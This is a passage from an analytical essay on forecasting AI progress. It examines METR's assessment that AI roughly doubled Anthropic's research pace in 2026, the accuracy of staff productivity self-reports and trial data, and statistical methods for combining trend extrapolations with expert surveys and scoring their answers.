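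A doubling in the pace of progress is more surprising than it sounds, because research on methods must more than double its pace if compute's contribution stays the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the company's methods use that compute. Suppose that each contributes one unit of progress in an ordinary year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so research on methods must advance three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, that research would have to advance two and a half times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

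### A jump or a steeper line

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above the company's previous trend. Public data left open whether this single score meant that progress had sped up, or that Anthropic had made one unusually large model and would return to its old pace from a higher level. The unreleased models helped METR with this question.

Anthropic's own calculations that spring show that one model could settle little, because the estimated speed-up depended heavily on which release marked the change in trend. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the old one. Outsiders therefore had a public estimate close to METR's figure seven months before that figure came out, but good reason not to trust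 it.

Scores from later models can help distinguish the two explanations, since they should run parallel to the old line after a one-time jump but move further and further from it if the acceleration lasts. The three internal models that METR could see, Models 2, 3 and 4, made a lasting acceleration more plausible. The private information in this case was a few additional data points, and anyone who had them could have extended the chart.

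Both explanations may be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or about 25 points a year compared with METR's 29. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises the level once, whereas a steeper line adds more each year.

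The same post gives a rough measure of the insiders' lead over the public. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than released Anthropic models with the same dates on the chart, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. Model 4 scored higher still. For much of 2026, Anthropic's staff may therefore have had access to only slightly better models than the public, but a larger advantage in knowing whether the new pace would last.

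METR's confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wrote that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. METR had other reasons to reject such a low figure, but Anthropic removed many of them from the public version.

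### How little outsiders had expected

According to the report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration because improvements become harder to find over time and progress depends on growth in compute. They thought a marked acceleration would probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast. The internal evidence persuaded most of the team that this had happened.

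Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had a formal model to compare with METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives a similar figure, 1.72.

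Less than three months earlier, the Project had published several forecasts from its model, each using a different researcher's assumptions. The most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The Project estimated that events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many critics had considered far too fast.

| Source | Date | Estimate or forecast | Had seen inside data |
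|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | Before METR's report | 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | No |
| AI Futures Project, fastest version | August 2026 | Under 4% chance of 1.7 times or more from AI by November | No |
| Anthropic, private risk report | August 2026 | Just under 2 times, possibly more | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | By early November 2026 | 1.7 times | Yes |
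| METR | November 2026 | 1.9 times on the index | Yes |

Some of these figures concern all progress and others only the part caused by AI, so they aren't strictly comparable, but everyone in the table who had seen inside data gave a higher figure than the outsiders had thought likely, as the information view predicts. However, two of Anthropic's estimates appeared in public documents before METR's report. By late September, outsiders could have read that progress had sped up by at least half. Little of the acceleration was still secret by then, and the larger disagreement was over whether to believe Anthropic.

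Many outsiders changed their forecasts after METR's report. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

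In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson separates two questions that other readers tended to merge. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, because it was better at this work and improving faster than he had realised, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the view that a lack of compute stops extra research effort from helping at all, but compute could still become a bottleneck later.

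He also shows why the acceleration matters even if one doubts METR's 80 percent. If AI contributed little, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, which is also a reason to expect faster improvement in future. A reader who rejects both conclusions must also reject the acceleration itself.

Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project did not see Anthropic's files. They changed their minds because they trusted METR, so their reactions do not independently confirm what METR found. If METR misread the evidence, they were misled too. The people who saw the data and changed their minds were METR's own team, and their judgments were not independent of one another either, because they knew each other, worked from the same material and talked to the same employees.

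The new forecasts also depend on assumptions that the inside data did not test. One of the AI Futures Project's methods runs its existing model many times and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. This gives a median date of February 2027 for an AI that could replace the researchers. But the model had given such a match a chance of less than 4 percent, which may mean that the model is wrong. If it is, the few remaining simulations are weak evidence. The Project's researchers looked for faults in their model and reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of these, which gives late 2027, required no secret information. It extends a chart that Anthropic had already published, showing how much of its research AI could do at different levels of independence.

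### The public and private August reports

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a rare comparison between what a company told the public and what it told a confidential reviewer. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

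METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It judged that the public report understated this by saying "less than two", which was accurate but which a reader could easily have taken to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by the time Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. A result just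 below 2 was therefore more convenient for the company than one just above.

That doesn't show that convenience affected the wording. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and commercial secrecy also gave the company a reason to be vague. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

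Anthropic changed its public position while preparing to sell shares. In an amended prospectus early in November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment, filed on 10 November, it determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document about Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated only a day earlier. In that document, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

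The two positions are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. The filing is therefore partly an insiders' forecast, and Anthropic had unusually strong reason not to fake it, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can partly check the forecast when Anthropic's next models appear. If their results fall back towards the old trend, Anthropic's expectation was wrong. If they keep improving at about twice the old rate, Anthropic was right about the pace, though outsiders would still need evidence that AI was the cause.

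McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy, ETV Bharat reports. The filing showed where it stood but didn't give outsiders the evidence they needed to check METR's figures.

### How far to trust METR's test

Despite the limits of METR's assessment, its first main finding, that Anthropic sped up, is fairly well supported because it rests largely on test scores. The second, that AI caused most of the acceleration, is weaker because it depends more on interviews, internal analyses and judgement. METR also used an informal staff poll about productivity, which it treated as very weak evidence.

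Anthropic supplied the data, chose which requests to refuse and decided what the public could read. Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that staff talk of acceleration because of what they have seen, and a 50 percent chance that they would talk that way anyway. If a review would find a doubling 80 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, finding one raises the probability of the first case to 80 percent. If relying on the company's data increases the 20 percent figure to 50, finding a doubling raises that probability only to about 62 percent.

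Several facts make outright manipulation unlikely. METR had expected less acceleration, was free to choose its methods, and published a criticism of Anthropic's report. A subtler problem is that METR's team spent eleven weeks with people who already believed in the acceleration, and interviews can pass on a company's shared view as well as its evidence. The test scores are less open to this problem, so they are the more convincing part of the case, even though METR found the redacted evidence more informative.

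The approaching share offering also gave Anthropic a motive, which could have been to overstate progress to attract investors or to understate it to avoid regulators. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its report. Anthropic had good reason to want a credible outside report in the news, but the threshold warnings appeared in a prospectus, where the company also had to disclose risks.

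The index has a bias that affects honest insiders as much as anyone, because it consists of tasks with a clear specification and an answer that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. A laboratory can train its models more easily on clear tasks, so it may see its fastest progress in the work that is least informative about a researcher's whole job. METR also noted that the index could err in the other direction, since it has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

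Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch's public index, on which it is based. Todd writes in his newsletter post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of why. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more programming and multi-step tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He considers programming and multi-step tasks more relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research. That is a reason to watch Anthropic's index, but it also means that a doubling on it need not be a doubling of AI's general abilities.

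The starting period may also exaggerate the change. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow. If so, even a real doubling from that rate would be a smaller increase over Anthropic's usual rate. This matters especially for Anthropic's threshold, which uses the fastest sustained earlier rate rather than an average.

The assessment covers a single company, so it can't show that progress across the field has doubled. Anthropic could have caught up by adopting methods its rivals had discovered first. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google but little or none from Anthropic, because it had not released anything as detailed. The slow growth he found on real tasks and the fast growth METR found on tests may both be accurate, since they describe different companies and different kinds of work.

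Although METR had access to Anthropic's files, it expressed little confidence in its conclusion about the next twelve months. It found no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in that time, but its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic has since added a limit of its own. Amodei announced in the essay of 30 November that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the delay. Employees could have known about the change before the public did, and that knowledge might have helped them more than another test score in answering a question about Anthropic's models in mid-2027.

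## Whether staff can judge how much AI speeds up their own work

METR gave little weight to productivity polls at Anthropic, although the people who answered them used the company's best models every day. Engineers should find it easier to judge whether AI helped them last week than to predict when HLMI will arrive. If they get even this wrong, their first-hand experience is also weaker evidence about the future, because insiders who say that AI is moving fast are often describing their own work. Companies also use such answers to judge safety. In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it concluded that one of its models could not automate AI research.

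Self-reported uplift is a worker's own estimate of how many times more productive AI makes them. The worker has to compare what they did with AI to what they would have done without it, which they never saw.

### A coin flip for every task

Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this judgement in a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed repairs and improvements they wanted to make to large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided for each one whether they could use AI. They worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code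 editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available from February to June 2025.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

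A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. Their estimate was only 4 percentage points closer to the truth than before they did the work, and it was still off by 39 points.

The machine-learning experts, who included people from frontier laboratories, made less accurate estimates than the programmers. This was despite Becker and colleagues having told them how the trial worked, which projects it covered and how much experience the programmers had with AI tools.

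The measured times are the programmers' own records of how long they spent on each task. They could still misjudge AI's effect on their speed because nobody did the same task twice. A programmer who finished a task in two hours with AI couldn't compare that with their time on the same task without AI.

The study tested early-2025 tools in an unusual setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers already knew the projects well, and only 44 percent of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warn that many of the causes were specific to this setting, and that later models might speed up the same people. The confidence interval for the slowdown is also wide, from 2 to 39 percent. But even if the slowdown was only 2 percent,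 the programmers were badly wrong to believe they had saved a fifth of their time.

### Programmers who would not go back

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, with newer tools. When AI was allowed, tasks took the returning programmers 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new programmers 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

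METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

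A trial can miss a very large gain if programmers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. For example, AI might cut the time a programmer needs by 90 percent on half of their tasks and save no time on the other half. If they submit only tasks from the other half, the trial will find no benefit. Task times had also become harder to interpret, because some people worked on one task while an AI agent worked on another.

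METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". The intervals alone do not justify that, since both are consistent with no effect, but METR also relies on its conversations with participants and on the likely direction of the selection bias. Its conclusion is plausible, but the most rigorous method for checking self-reports stopped working just as the self-reports began to rise quickly.

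### From 1.5 times to 12 times at Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how AI affects their work, but most rounds used a different question or a different group of people.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more productive Claude makes them | 50% more, or 1.5 times |
| Early 2026 | 16 employees | Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | After follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly |
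| March 2026 | 130 people in a Slack poll | How much Mythos Preview raises their output | Median of 4 times |
| A few months before October 2026 | Staff using Mythos 5 | How much more productive it makes them | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Staff using the most capable internal model, in informal Slack polls | How much more productive it makes them | About 12 times |

The 2025 study was the most thorough. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, Anthropic also held 53 interviews and analysed records of how staff used Claude. Staff reported using it in 60 percent of their work. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) compares this with an internal survey a year earlier, when they reported 28 percent and a 20 percent gain in productivity. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models available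 when it collected the 2025 data.

The March figure comes from a Slack poll that Anthropic cited in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that readers could not tell what Anthropic meant by productivity, how long people had spent on their answers, or how much Anthropic believed the result. He guessed that AI helped as much as having everybody work 1.55 times as fast, and he suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

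News reports describe the October polls differently. The Indian Express reported that users of the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reported that they estimated the model let them work up to 12 times faster. These claims differ because 12 times is an average in one and a maximum in the other, and because working faster doesn't necessarily mean producing more of value.

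According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. The October respondents were also the people using the strongest model, who may have had the most to gain from it.

### Faster work and more valuable work

A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of 12 can honestly report working 12 times as fast. But they might never have built the chart by hand, and the project might have been almost as good without it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, 27 percent of the work staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done.

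In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2 times. It intended two of these questions to be nearly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably, so even careful wording did not produce a stable figure.

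METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the benefit was in speed or quantity rather than value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But the staff may instead have overcorrected, or done work where AI helps less. Selection is also a problem for the whole survey, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

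Records of AI use can replace some of the guesswork, although they don't remove the problem of value. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the programming agent Claude Code in January. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and a METR researcher compared this with the time the staff had actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher called them a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. A figure like 12 can therefore fairly describe how much faster somebody does their AI-assisted tasks and still greatly overstate what AI adds to their work.

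### How a twelvefold gain can fit a doubled pace

Even if the twelvefold figure were exact for the tasks that people had in mind, it would not make Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. The pace of progress, the rate at which measured model capability rises, also depends on work that AI speeds up less. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

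1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 55 of them 12 times as fast, those 55 hours shrink to 4.6 while the other 45 stay the same. The project now takes 49.6 hours, so the overall speed roughly doubles. The 55 percent share is hypothetical, chosen so that a twelvefold gain on that part of the work produces this doubling.

By the same formula, a large jump in the poll result can add little to the speed of the whole project. If AI still speeds up 55 percent of the work, a sixfold gain on that portion makes the whole project 1.85 times faster and a twelvefold gain makes it 2.02 times faster, so doubling the poll result raises the overall speed by only 9 percent. An infinitely fast AI would still leave 45 hours of work, for a total speed-up of 2.2 times. Extending a twelvefold gain to 65 percent of the work would do more, raising the total to 2.5 times. Forecasters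 would therefore learn more from knowing which tasks AI still can't speed up than from knowing whether the figure for the others is 6 or 12.

But the formula assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work, and Anthropic's staff clearly have not. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had been half the job, and every project had needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. Staff must now be writing much more code for each hour of thinking, planning and discussion.

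Kwa therefore uses a production function, an equation that relates what people put in to what they get out. The simplest version allows extra code to make up partly for a lack of other work:

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If a researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Assuming that code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work hardly changes the result. The value of each line of code is a bigger source of uncertainty. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by that factor, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers the gain to around 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, well below the staff's median of 4 in March, although he did not count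 any help with tasks other than coding. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

If researchers produce 2.5 times as much, their company's overall progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from better methods rather than more training compute, and that the rate of progress on methods is proportional to staff speed raised to the power of 0.55. If everybody worked four times as fast, methods would then improve about 2.15 times as fast and models about 1.75 times as fast. Staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast for models to improve twice as fast.

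Under these assumptions, a true twelvefold gain would make models improve almost three times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone corresponds to staff working about 3.7 times as fast, so the October polls would be too high by a factor of three. But Greenblatt also considers a power of 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with that value a twelvefold gain speeds up progress by 1.74 times, almost exactly the AI Futures Project's estimate. The measured pace is therefore consistent with the staff exaggerating threefold or not at all.

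The timing of METR's pace estimate adds to the uncertainty, because it covers the year since October 2025, and for most of that year staff had weaker tools than they did in October 2026. If the twelvefold gain is real, much of its effect on model capability has yet to appear.

### Surveys as evidence about safety thresholds

By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the tests the company used to judge how close they were to automating research, so its February risk report relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

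The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45 percent would have chosen the same answer as sixteen who thought it was 1 percent, though their estimates would imply very different levels of danger. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

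The survey may also have steered staff towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use it to help rule a stricter safety level in or out. The key question then appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 at first chose a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But people who misread a question can err in either direction, and Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one person counted as a no had never directly answered.

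METR's experience with its own trials made it doubt that staff could answer accurately even with better wording. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge how much more the model could do with better tools. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

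The productivity polls probably overstate how useful AI is, whereas this survey was more likely to understate what it can do, so no single adjustment would correct both.

Using a survey result to judge whether a threshold has been met adds another source of error. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress. When the March poll gave a median uplift of 4 times, Anthropic estimated that reaching the threshold would take about ten times that uplift, or roughly 40. By October the poll results had reached only 12, yet METR estimated that the pace had already about doubled, mostly because of AI. A company that had waited for its staff to report a fortyfold gain would have missed the change. Greenblatt had called Anthropic's estimate implausible in the spring, since the required uplift was only 5.3 times in his own model and about 8 in the AI Futures Project's.

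### Changes and levels

If people always exaggerated by the same factor, a rise in their self-reports from 4 to 12 would still mean the true gain had tripled, whatever its size.

METR's data offers some support for this. Its survey respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and reported 2 times for March 2026, an increase by a factor of 1.5. In the trials, AI first added 19 percent to programmers' time and later cut the returning programmers' time by 18 percent, which is also an improvement of about 1.5 times (1.19 / 0.82). The two methods therefore give fairly similar estimates of the change, but different estimates of the level in early 2025, when survey respondents thought AI had helped and the trial found that it had slowed people down.

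The match could easily be a coincidence. The survey and the trials involved different people, the confidence intervals were wide, and the later trial probably understated the gain. Respondents also gave their 2025 figure from memory, and people who feel much faster now may remember being slower then.

At Anthropic, too, self-reports rose alongside merged code per contributor, which went from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. So the staff's sense of rapid change had a basis in what they were doing. But engineers may feel three times as productive simply because they see three times as much code, in which case both measures contain the same error.

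The exaggeration may also grow. As people get used to a stronger model, they give it more of the work it does well, including tasks they would once have skipped. The gap between how much faster they work and how much more value they produce then widens with each model, so a doubling of the speedup reported in polls overstates the improvement as well as the speedup itself. For now, I would trust self-reports to show whether AI is becoming more useful, but not how much more useful.

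To test whether employees exaggerate by a constant factor, a company would have to ask the same employees the same question about value before and after several model releases, and compare their answers with a measure that doesn't depend on their impressions. To get that measure, it could randomly choose some teams to work without AI for a few weeks each time, if they agreed. Records of real work, such as the OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would be cheaper but would not show what staff could have done without AI. If employees reported a 4x gain when the measured gain was 2x, and 12x when it was 6x, the polls would correctly show how much the gain had grown. If the measured gain had reached only 3x by the second survey, most of the reported rise would have been exaggeration.

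METR hopes to survey the same respondents again. They expected AI to raise the value of their work 2.5 times by March 2027, and asking them again then would show how well they predicted their own later answers. Because both figures would be self-reports, even a perfect match would not show that either was accurate.

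## How to use and design expert surveys in AI forecasts

A forecaster usually can't rerun an existing survey of AI experts with better questions, so they have to decide how much its results should change an estimate already based on public evidence. Someone designing a new survey can include some of the comparisons that existing surveys lack.

### Using a survey that already exists

Before reading a survey's answers, it helps to work out what the respondents could have seen, which depends on when they answered as well as where they worked. The latest AI Impacts answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so any unpublished results that the few laboratory respondents had in mind had probably come out or become outdated by then. A reader in late 2026 should treat that round as a judgement of old public evidence. A staff poll published within a week of the answers might still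 reveal information that isn't public.

Respondents' inside knowledge also has to be relevant to the period the question covers. It counts for little on a question about 2045, so the forecaster should treat a laboratory employee like any other well-read researcher.

The forecaster also needs a starting estimate that doesn't come from the survey, usually a trend extrapolation. It is best to choose the data series and type of curve before reading the survey, because anyone who has seen the experts' answer can find a trend that agrees with it. Applying the same extrapolation method to earlier years shows how far off its forecasts typically are.

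Suppose we want to forecast the best released model's score on a hard test a year from now. The trend gives 40 points, with a standard error (its typical miss) of 10. Insiders predict 60. Their past forecasts were 8 points too high on average, and even with those 8 points subtracted, they typically missed by 15.

The correction for bias comes first, and turns 60 into 52. The forecaster then weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. If *T* is the trend, *S* the survey answer, *b* its bias, and σ<sub>T</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> the two standard errors, the combined estimate is

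(*T* / σ<sub>T</sub>² + (*S* − *b*) / σ<sub>S</sub>²) / (1 / σ<sub>T</sub>² + 1 / σ<sub>S</sub>²)

With these numbers, the combined forecast is (40/100 + 52/225) / (1/100 + 1/225), or 43.7. The insiders' answer of 60 moves the forecast up from 40 by less than 4 points.

That calculation assumes that the trend and the insiders make unrelated errors, which is unlikely. The insiders have looked at the same chart, and if the chart misleads, it misleads them too. Counting both at full weight then counts the chart twice. The formula that allows for this is

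*T* + *w* × (*S* − *b* − *T*), where *w* = (σ<sub>T</sub>² − ρσ<sub>T</sub>σ<sub>S</sub>) / (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>T</sub>σ<sub>S</sub>)

and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. At a correlation of 0.5, *w* is (100 − 75) / (100 + 225 − 150), or 0.14, and the estimate is 41.7. At a correlation of two-thirds *w* falls to zero, and the insiders add nothing to a chart that anybody could have drawn.

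| Assumption | Weight on the insiders | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 8 corrected, independent errors | 31% | 43.7 |
| Bias of 8 corrected, errors correlated at 0.5 | 14% | 41.7 |
| No bias correction, independent errors | 31% | 46.2 |
| Insiders actually run 8 points too low, independent errors | 31% | 48.6 |
| Bias of 8 estimated from only four past questions, independent errors | 26% | 43.1 |

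The last row accounts for uncertainty in the bias estimate. If insiders typically miss by 15 points after correction, a bias averaged over four questions has a standard error of 15 / √4, or 7.5, so a measured bias of 8 is barely distinguishable from zero. Adding the square of 7.5 to the insiders' variance lowers their weight slightly.

For AI, most of these inputs are guesses. The trend's standard error is the easiest to estimate, although it depends on which trend the forecaster picks. Nobody has a reliable figure for the insiders' bias, and even its direction is unclear, because laboratory leaders have tended to name dates that were somewhat too early, while experts in general have mostly underestimated test scores. Nobody has published the correlation between insiders' errors and a trend line's errors. With enough resolved questions, an encompassing test would provide estimates of both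 the weight and the bias, since its slope estimates *w* and its constant estimates −*w* × *b*. No HLMI question has resolved, so any precise weight on experts' HLMI dates is a guess.

Double counting gets worse when a forecaster combines several surveys. People who answer surveys also read other surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, so these sources are not fully independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that expert surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience might exist. Some based their answers partly on other experts' AI timelines, and one cited an AI Impacts survey. Another response used 0.1 percent as the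 floor for 2030 because a published paper had used that figure. The paper had chosen it to be generous to sceptics and said the true chance was much higher.

The earlier formula for colleagues who influence one another also applies to surveys with correlated errors. Three surveys whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or 1.15, independent surveys. Someone who has read one of them carefully therefore gains little by averaging in the other two.

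### Paying for accuracy

A survey designer has to give respondents a reason to think hard and answer honestly. When someone can later check the answers, the designer can do this with a proper scoring rule, under which respondents expect their best score from reporting what they believe.

The Brier score is proper. If a respondent believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

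*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The respondent controls only the first part, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70 and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 90. A rule that penalized people by the distance between their report and the outcome would encourage exaggeration, because the same person would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70 percent and only 0.30 by saying 100.

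*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concludes that scoring against the truth is better whenever the truth will be available. Respondents then have no reason to consider what others will say. They still do best by answering honestly if each answer has only some chance of being scored, so a panel could answer fifty questions and be paid for its accuracy on ten drawn at random.

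Proper scoring assumes that respondents care only about their average reward. A cautious person will shade answers towards 50 percent, because answering exactly 50 percent guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, measured people's attitudes to risk and used them to correct their reported beliefs about share prices. The corrected probabilities came closer to adding up as probabilities should, but still did not do so fully.

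Rewarding accurate forecasts has two further problems that matter more for AI. First, a $100 reward can't outweigh a respondent's belief that a high forecast protects shares worth a million dollars, if they think anyone will trace the answer to them. Second, questions about the distant future resolve too late for a reward to be useful. Lehmann points out that rewards also fail for questions about a global catastrophe, because experts will find a prize paid afterwards unattractive.

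### The truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

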